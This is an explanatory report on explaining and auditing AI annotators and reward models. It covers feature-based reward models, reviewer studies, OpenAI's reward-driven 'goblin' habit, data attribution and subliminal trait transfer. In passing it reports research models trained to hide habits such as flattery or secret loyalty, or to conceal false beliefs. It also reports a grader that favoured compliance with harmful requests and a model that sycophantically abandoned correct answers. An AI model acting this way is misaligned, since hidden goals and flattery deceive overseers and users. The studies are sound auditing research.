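Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to name the features, and some names seem not to fit the examples. A feature named "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of the texts that activates it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature mainly detects polite closing lines, SARM is rewarding a stock phrase, though the name suggests it rewards attention to ethics. The feature "Derogatory and offensive" activates on a bar joke about nationalities, but also on advice to live frugally and move often. One sentence about reusable code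 is an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". The prompt to GPT-4o included only texts that activated the feature, which is the weak kind of evidence in Lamsiyah and colleagues' scheme.

SARM's accuracy was good for its size. On RewardBench 2, a set of preference tests, the largest version scored 73.6. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 72.5 with about six times as many parameters, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. But SARM did much worse than GPT-4.1 on factual accuracy (68.5 against 82.9) and made up for it elsewhere, especially at staying focused on the question (96.0 against 73.4). Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all eight open reward models in the comparison.

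When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features helped. They don't compare SARM with a conventional reward model trained on the same layers and data, which would show how much making the model readable lowers its score.

To test whether a developer can change SARM's preferences, the researchers found the feature most associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to other safety questions rose clearly, while scores for all other answers, including unsafe ones, hardly moved. This control is useful, but it is weak evidence that the feature's name is accurate. The score is a weighted sum of features, so changing one feature's weight must change the score wherever that feature is active, and the experiment mainly shows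 which answers activate it. A feature that detected stock refusals could well produce the same result.

### SparseRM and the features of true answers

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses an existing autoencoder to choose which directions to read. For each feature, it subtracts the share of rejected answers in which the feature is active from the share of preferred answers in which it is active, so a feature active in 70% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones gets a value of 0.5. It keeps the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. To score a new answer, it measures how far the answer's activation points along each of the 256 features' directions and feeds those measurements to a small neural network, which outputs the score.

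For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models give truthful answers, they looked up the ten most prominent features on Neuronpedia, a public website that describes such features. They list four that they consider directly related to judging whether a statement is correct:

- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

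Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has an internal mechanism for judging correctness, but the frequencies alone can't establish that. If the true answers in the dataset deny popular beliefs more often than the false ones do, a feature for negation will separate the two without tracking truth. They don't switch the features off to see whether the preferences change. Their small network also combines the directions in ways that are harder to interpret than SARM's sum. It uses a direction even when the autoencoder would treat that feature as inactive, and the feature's name doesn't describe that case.

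SparseRM picked the preferred answer in 93.6% of TruthfulQA pairs, 94.4% of pairs from a safety dataset and 90.2% of pairs from a collection of harmful requests. Those figures look less impressive beside two simpler versions:

| Input to the small network | TruthfulQA | Safety | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Random directions | 90.7% | 93.0% | 88.0% |
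| The whole activation | 93.6% | 94.7% | 90.3% |

Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the named features, though they may help when the data changes. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter a student's training data. Students trained on the data SparseRM filtered scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on data filtered by the version that reads the whole activation.

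### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in autoencoders trained with some parts fixed at random values or forced to stay close to them. These did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on three standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well language models could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. A plausible name and a successful edit are therefore not enough to show that training found the model's own features.

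They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The TopK type, which SARM uses, recovered 43%. An autoencoder might therefore miss something like a rule about a dialect that appears in few messages.

When the developer already knows the property she wants to detect, a probe usually works better than an autoencoder. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), another test on artificial data, probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, though the probes were trained on the correct answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap in steering a model to write in a chosen language. Directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while directions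 built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

If the studio ran an open annotator and suspected the dialect, it could test that suspicion without an autoencoder. It could ask speakers of the dialect to write a few hundred harmless messages both with and without the dialect, and compute the average difference between the annotator's activations on the two versions. It could then subtract that difference from the activations while the annotator relabels the dialect messages. If most of the 8,000 false alarms disappeared, the 1,000 truly toxic messages kept their labels, and subtracting a random direction of the same size had little effect, the studio would have good evidence that the dialect was causing the errors. If it didn't suspect the dialect, it could use an autoencoder to list the features most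 often active in messages labelled toxic, and have people who know the game's players read the messages that activate each feature before trusting the feature's name.

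## Whether explanations help people catch wrong labels

Suppose the studio has moderators approve labels before they enter the training data, and shows them an explanation beside each label. The explanations might help the moderators understand the annotator well enough to predict how it will label a new message, help them find more of its wrong labels, or simply make them trust it more.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the last two effects. If the annotator labels 92 of 100 messages correctly, a moderator who approves every label is also right 92% of the time, but she catches none of the 8 errors. An explanation that makes her approve more labels will raise her accuracy on the 92 correct labels and lower it on the 8 wrong ones, so a useful study has to report her accuracy on each group separately.

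### Predicting what the annotator will do

Gajcin and colleagues tested how well people understood an LLM judge with the help of GloVE, their method for merging explanations of single verdicts into general rules. They split 18 people from their own organisation into two groups. One group saw GloVE's rules for the judge, and the other saw the rules from GELPE, the older method based on important words. Each person then predicted whether the judge would call each of ten prompts harmful or harmless.

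The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, while guessing would give about 50%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and amounts to about two answers in 90 if the groups were the same size. Both groups had explanations, so the study can't show whether either set of rules was better than no explanation.

Gajcin and colleagues call the improvement in understanding marginal and report that participants struggled to comprehend the rules. Part of the reason for the small improvement may be that the rules' fidelity on this dataset was only 60–74%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions. The GloVE group was more satisfied on every measure, but the clearest difference, in perceived usefulness, was only just significant (p = 0.04).

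### Explanations that an expert rejects

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a classifier that predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted the passages that mattered most to the prediction. For ten cases in which the court had found a violation, a legal expert read only those passages and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were sufficient to reach it. The expert judged ISR's passages both unsupportive and insufficient in nine cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based".

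MaRC had nevertheless scored well on two measures of faithfulness. Both use the classifier's confidence p in its original prediction. When editing the text lowers that confidence, they simplify to

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(\text{passages only}) - p(\text{blank})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{blank})}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{passages removed})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{blank})}.$$

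Suppose the confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.50 on a blank text, 0.80 on the passages alone and 0.70 on the text without them. The sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its passages alone were hardly more informative than random ones.

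The expert judged the passages against the law, while the two measures assess them against the classifier. If the classifier predicts violations from dates and paragraph numbers, a faithful explanation will look like nonsense to a lawyer, and one that looks sensible will be false. The expert's disagreement therefore shows that a lawyer can't use the passages to check a prediction, but not that the passages are unfaithful. The classifier might rely on the wrong things, or the method might extract passages badly. The expert noticed that some passages cut off key legal facts mid-sentence. The evidence on faithfulness is also mixed, because neither method came first in a further test that removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the classifier.

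The study is small, and only one expert judged the ten main cases, but the distinction also applies to the studio. If a moderator objects that a dialect word is no reason to call a message toxic, the explanation may still be accurate, and she may have found a bias in the annotator.

### The pull of a suggested label

A reviewer who sees an explanation usually sees the label too, and the label alone can change her decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with over 7,000 annotations. The July 2025 preprint reports 410 annotators, and the later published version reports 350.

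In the main task, online workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that credited an AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. None of these conditions included reasons for the suggested labels, so the experiment can't show what an explanation would have added.

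The suggestions saved no time. Unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to answer a short question about the suggestions' quality. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They also followed the suggestions closely, as the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose shows:

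| How many of the five workers had to choose the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

This changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. The unaided workers assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while those who saw the suggestions as plain text assigned it to 19. The different labels also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B, whose suggestions another group saw, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

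Some of the extra labels may have been right. Themes are a matter of judgment, the unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and the suggestions may have helped other workers notice themes that the unaided workers missed. But a test set can't measure a model fairly if the model's suggestions influenced the labels used as correct answers.

The studio's audit could fail in the same way. If the moderators see the biased annotator's labels first and accept 60 of the 80 errors it made in 1,000 messages, the audit would record 98% accuracy instead of 92%. The statistical correction from earlier would subtract 2 percentage points instead of 8, and the studio would report that 28% of its chat is toxic when the true figure is 22%.

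### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did separate right answers from wrong ones. They had 80 online workers each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to make them hard to verify. ChatGPT, at that time using GPT-3.5, explained its verdict on each claim and was right about 78% of them. Each worker saw one of five kinds of help:

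| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% of the time with passages. Reading an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Overall, people who read the explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every ChatGPT verdict.

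People who resisted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* also identifies inconsistencies among the features that affect how much people rely on an answer. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their errors harder to spot.

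Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report that reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and explanations written after the answer all created false trust. They consider two-sided explanations a first step towards reducing it.

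Si and colleagues can't tell whether the reasons or the verdict misled people, because the explanation contained both. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw no machine output, only a label, or a label with an explanation. According to a summary by Megagon, the research lab behind the study, wrong labels made people less accurate, and adding an explanation didn't change that. When the label was right, people were more accurate with the label than without it, and more accurate still with an explanation. Overall, explanations improved accuracy when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, but made no significant difference when they identified the position a text takes.

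*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In its study, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the paper doesn't report separate results for cases where the model was wrong, so the volunteers may simply have followed a model that was usually right.

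The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends on which labels the reviewer sees. Suppose the rates that Si and colleagues found applied to the studio's moderators. If the annotator were right about 92% of the messages under review, moderators would be right 83% of the time with explanations and 77% with source material instead, which for chat would be the surrounding messages and the written policy. But a studio that wants to find errors will send its moderators the doubtful labels. If only 40% of those were right, moderators would be right 56% of the time with explanations and 64% with source material.

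### A procedure for reviewing labels

No study described here tested a complete review procedure, but the results suggest one:

1. The studio picks messages where the label and the explanation conflict, and adds a random sample of the rest.
2. It mixes in some messages with labels it knows to be wrong.
3. The reviewer reads each message with the preceding chat and the policy, and records her own label before she sees the annotator's.
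4. If the two labels differ, she sees the annotator's label and explanation and may change her mind. The studio keeps both her first and her final label.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and later labelled without seeing the model's answers. Labelling blind took them about 50% longer, and their agreement fell only slightly. The small drop suggests that seeing a model's labels doesn't sway people on every task as strongly as Schroeder and colleagues found, but two people are too few to tell. For its audit, the studio should use the labels people give before they see the AI annotator's, because the annotator hasn't influenced them.

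A program can help catch wrong labels by looking for conflicts between labels and explanations. For example, the annotator might label a message toxic but describe it as "a friendly joke between teammates", or its label might stay the same after someone deletes the words the explanation cites. Wang and colleagues trained a separate verifier model to find labels likely to be wrong. It used 70 features of the text, 7 of the label and 73 of the explanation, and found wrong labels better than a standard method based on the annotator's own probabilities. Explanations may therefore be more useful for choosing which labels people review than for helping people judge whether a label is right.

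The random sample is there because many errors produce no conflict, as when the biased annotator supports a wrong label with "the tone is hostile". If the errors that reviewers find share a pattern, the studio may do better to correct the prompt than individual labels. *CALICO* (2026) describes an annotation system built around this idea, in which people can inspect and refine the prompts and record each version.

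The studio plants errors by taking messages whose correct labels several moderators have agreed on, attaching a wrong label to each, and having a language model write a rationale for it. If reviewers correct 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. If they also find 56 real errors in a random sample of 1,000 messages, the estimated total number of real errors in the sample is 56 / 0.70 = 80. The studio must remove the planted labels before it trains the filter.

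This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions strongly affected workers' labels, but easy test questions did not reveal this. The questions checked that workers understood the task, and those for the New York quotes used ones on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The studio should plant borderline messages as well as obvious ones, and draw them from every region where people play.

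The studio can also use planted errors to test whether explanations help its own reviewers. It can show reviewers the label and explanation for a random half of the planted errors, and only the label for the other half. It would need about 93 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. It should do the same with labels it knows are right, because explanations that make reviewers more suspicious of every label would also raise the catch rate.

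## Tracing a trained model's habit back to its annotator

Label review catches errors before training, but sometimes developers notice a problem only afterwards, when the student shows a habit that nobody intended. They then have to trace the habit back to the labels or scores that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, which began because the company's chat models kept mentioning goblins.

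### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

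Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that they were concentrated in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one named "Nerdy" used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) that asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Compared with the other 97.5% of responses, that is

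$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as many mentions per response. A fashion for goblins on the internet should have affected the settings more evenly. The prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but mentions had grown from release to release, so staff suspected that training was amplifying them.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because requests for fantasy stories might produce both more of these words and higher scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

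Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion but from a much lower base. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which makes the habit still more likely. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

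OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and the company had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them. Removing the setting where a habit is most visible may therefore do little to change what the model has already learned.

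### What the account leaves out

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the reward difference, and a dataset counts towards the 76.2% whether answers with goblins scored slightly or much higher, so we can't tell how strong the preference was. It is probably real, though. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, but the smallest number that can produce this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). If each kind of answer were equally likely to score higher and the datasets were independent, answers with goblins would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

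The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because answers containing it may have been more playful in other ways. The account reports no test in which staff replaced "little goblin" with an equally playful phrase and scored the answer again. It also reports no retraining experiment with two models that differed only in whether they received the suspect reward.

Finally, the account doesn't specify what kind of scorer produced the reward. It could have been a reward model, an LLM judge, a rubric or something else, so a reader can't tell which methods for explaining annotators would have applied.

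### Why the habit spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested under controlled conditions how a habit spreads from one system prompt to others. They used example answers to teach small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt at a time, then measured mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When it was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the gap was 62 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed under the training prompt.

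That seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but earlier training changed the result. The researchers averaged these rates over three training prompts:

| Training | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With one of the three prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with one of the three | 72.8% | 68.0% |

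In Zhao and colleagues' tests, once a model mentioned goblins by default, further training under a single prompt raised mentions across all prompts. This fits the loop OpenAI describes, because reused answers could have made goblins part of its model's default style before later rewards reinforced them. The evidence is only suggestive, since the tests used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

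They also contained the habit by penalising changes in how the model behaved without a system prompt, which cut Qwen3-4B's mentions outside the training prompt from 39% to 4.5%.

### A procedure for tracing a habit

Suppose the studio's assistant starts calling every player "champ". The studio could follow the same steps as OpenAI and add the tests missing from its account:

1. Count "champ" per answer in every release and saved training checkpoint, to find when it started.
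2. Split the counts by setting, language and type of question, to find where it is concentrated.
3. Collect answers to the same questions with and without "champ", and compare their scores under every reward used in training. If the assistant learned from preferences instead, count how often the annotator chose the answer with "champ" over one without it.
4. Add "champ" to some answers, remove it from others, change nothing else, and score them again.
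5. Measure the habit in settings where the suspect reward didn't apply, and search any reused outputs for it.
6. Retrain without the suspect reward. If the suspects are individual labels, retrain once without them and once without the same number of random labels.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so the studio may have to test a smaller one. The procedure also requires counting the habit, which is easy when the habit is using a particular word but much harder when it is something like a tendency to give in to users.

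### Estimating each label's contribution

When the studio doesn't know which labels to suspect, it can turn to *training-data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One standard tool is the *influence function*. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models in this form:

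$$I_f(x_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here θ is the list of the trained model's weights, and f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the model's error on a set of trusted examples. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the change in the loss on example i as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and its inverse converts ∇ℓ into a change in the weights. The gradient ∇f converts that change into a change in the behaviour. The result estimates how fast f would change if example i counted slightly more in training.

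The biased annotator marked 9,000 of the 10,000 dialect messages as toxic. Suppose a very simple filter gives every dialect message the same score θ, and training minimises the average of ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "harmless". The best θ is 0.9. H is 1, so if f is the score itself, a "toxic" label has an influence of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Removing one of these labels lowers the score by about 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.00001.

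The formula therefore predicts that removing all 8,000 wrong labels would lower the score by 0.08, to 0.82. The true score would be 0.5, because 1,000 "toxic" and 1,000 "harmless" labels would remain. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes to the training data, but a systematic error consists of many labels that each have little effect. The ranking can still show which labels to inspect, but the studio has to retrain the model to learn what removing them does.

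H has a row and a column for every trained weight, so computing it directly is impossible for a large model. Min and colleagues trained 42 million weights on top of an 8-billion-parameter model, so their H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB. For 100,000 preference pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. The method they built on took 28.8 hours.

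One experiment tested whether influence scores find bad labels by reversing 6.56% of 15,000 human preferences to favour longer answers. Influence was measured on a trusted set in which the better answer was also concise. The scores ranked the reversed labels above the others with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. For labels reversed to favour flattery or agreement, the AUC was 0.71. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but trusted pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62.

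They also examined the original data, without planted errors. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. These labels came from people, but the method treats machine labels the same way. The trusted set has to target a particular bias, which is easier after training, when the developer has seen the habit.

### A habit traced to a machine grader

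In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a habit in OLMo 2, an open language model, to preference data based on GPT-4o's grades. The model complied with some harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It complied with 7.6% of such requests after training on 378,341 pairs of answers, but almost never before. Twenty models wrote the answers, GPT-4o graded them against a rubric, and the pipeline paired the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one.

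They traced this with activations instead of the Hessian. For a set of such requests, they took the average difference between the activations for a harmful answer and for a refusal. They computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. They then removed or reversed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The table gives the rate of harmful answers for their method, a gradient-based method related to influence functions, and a language model that rated each answer's toxicity.

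| | Random pairs | Gradients | Toxicity ratings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs removed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 30,000 pairs reversed | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Cost of ranking all pairs | – | $320 | $500 | $30 |

The activation method did best with 30,000 pairs, but simply rating toxicity worked better with 3,000. Reversing random pairs also lowered the rate, so finding the right labels can't account for the whole fall from 7.6% to 1.7%. Reversing 30,000 pairs reduced the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to about 68%.

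In many of the top-ranked pairs, GPT-4o had scored an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused. Xiao and Aranguri don't test why, but a developer could now edit those answers and have GPT-4o grade them again. They also showed that a habit can be reduced without knowing why the annotator favored it. Some of the 20 models had written an unusually large share of the suspect answers. When the researchers dropped every pair that involved the four most over-represented models, the rate fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they had ranked the pairs.

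### When attribution fails

Some habits can't be eliminated by removing a small set of training examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. They ranked the roughly 260,000 training pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000, but this had little effect. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the most responsible part of the data was enough to produce the habit. The habit came from which models had written the preferred and rejected answers, a cause that couldn't be seen in any single pair.

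Tracing a habit is difficult in other ways when it arises in reinforcement learning, as the goblins did. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit in a model with 1.5 billion parameters by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained a nonsense word. Attribution methods appeared to find those answers at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the habit, did about as well. The methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model at all. Scores for individual answers were also unstable, and a fresh sample of answers from the same model could reverse the result.

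Retraining gave much clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the answers that had received extra reward lowered the habit's rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. This is one researcher's work on one small model, but it supports comparing any attribution method with a ranking by gradient size, and repeating the comparison with new samples and new training runs.

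### Auditing a model without its training data

OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training outputs, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the habit.

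With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, when a second model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text rather than as chat. Access to activations helped with some models, but no tool that used them matched the best text-only tools. Visible habits such as flattery were easy to find by chat alone, and goblins probably would have been too. But finding a habit doesn't show which annotator taught it.

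*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method suited to finding word habits. It compares a model's scores for possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens that stand out. One test used a model trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the listed tokens. A similar comparison between two releases might have listed "goblin" before users noticed the habit, but only after the model had learned it.

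### Would explaining the reward have revealed the goblins?

Explaining the reward before training could have revealed the preference, but only with a method that generates hypotheses about properties nobody suspects. A summary such as "rewards playful language" might have predicted most scores without mentioning creatures, and nobody had a reason to test the effect of "goblin" by adding or removing the word.

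The best candidate is the kind of automated search that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran on a reward model, but it could easily have missed such a rare word. If one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin, a sample of 500 answers would contain none about 61% of the time. A developer could instead take all the answers from an early part of training and, for each word, compare the scores of answers that contain it with those of answers to the same task that don't. With 20,000 words, about 1,000 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the developer would need a stricter threshold and would then need to edit answers to confirm the effect of the words that passed. Repeating the comparison as training continues would help, because a rewarded word becomes more common.

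Someone would still have to recognise the result as a problem. The automated search leaves that decision to an LLM judge, which might well prefer the answer with a goblin when asked to assess a playful mentor. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". A developer who finds such a preference should therefore have people read answers that mention goblins repeatedly, including answers to users who never chose the Nerdy personality.

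## Traits that pass to the student without showing in the data

Some traits pass from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with them, an effect researchers call *subliminal learning*. Unlike OpenAI's goblins, these traits aren't visible in the training text, so no one can find them by searching it. Subliminal learning is the strongest reason to doubt that explaining an annotator's labels is enough, because a developer could have a convincing explanation of every label and still not know which traits the student will pick up.

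### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Most later studies follow their design. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it in four steps:

1. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt that says it loves cats.
2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
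3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

The researchers then ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often its answers contain the word "cat". In one test with a teacher that loved wolves, the student, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, though it had trained only on numbers.

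*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original study removed 23–38% of the number data, and that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. The effect was consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but Qwen2.5-7B picked up preferences for only some animals. Traits passed only if the teacher and student started from the same trained weights (a shared base model) or behaved very similarly.

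A reviewer who read the numbers would find nothing wrong with them. A faithful explanation of one answer would have to mention that the prompt about wolves made, say, a 7 slightly more likely than a 4. But even a developer who knew this would have no reason to expect the student to like wolves.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training on some trait then moves the teacher's weights by a small step εu. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about εJu, where the matrix J describes how each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η to match those outputs, its weights move by

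$$\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Ju, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \cdot \Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert Ju \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's step, u, whatever the inputs are about. If u was a gradient step towards the trait, the student also moves towards the trait or stays where it is. The argument no longer works if the two models start with different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons besides the teacher's step, and the same change in weights affects each model differently.

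The calculation applies only if the teacher has taken a single small step and the student trains on its exact outputs for one small step of plain gradient descent. But in the number experiments, the teacher usually differs from the student only in its prompt, and the student trains on digits rather than probabilities and takes many steps. The calculation also gives no lower limit on the size of the effect, so a developer can't use it to predict when the trait will be strong enough to notice.

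### An artefact of LoRA or one learned direction

Two papers from 2026 disagree about the cause. Most of the students in these experiments trained with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000.

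Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
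| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
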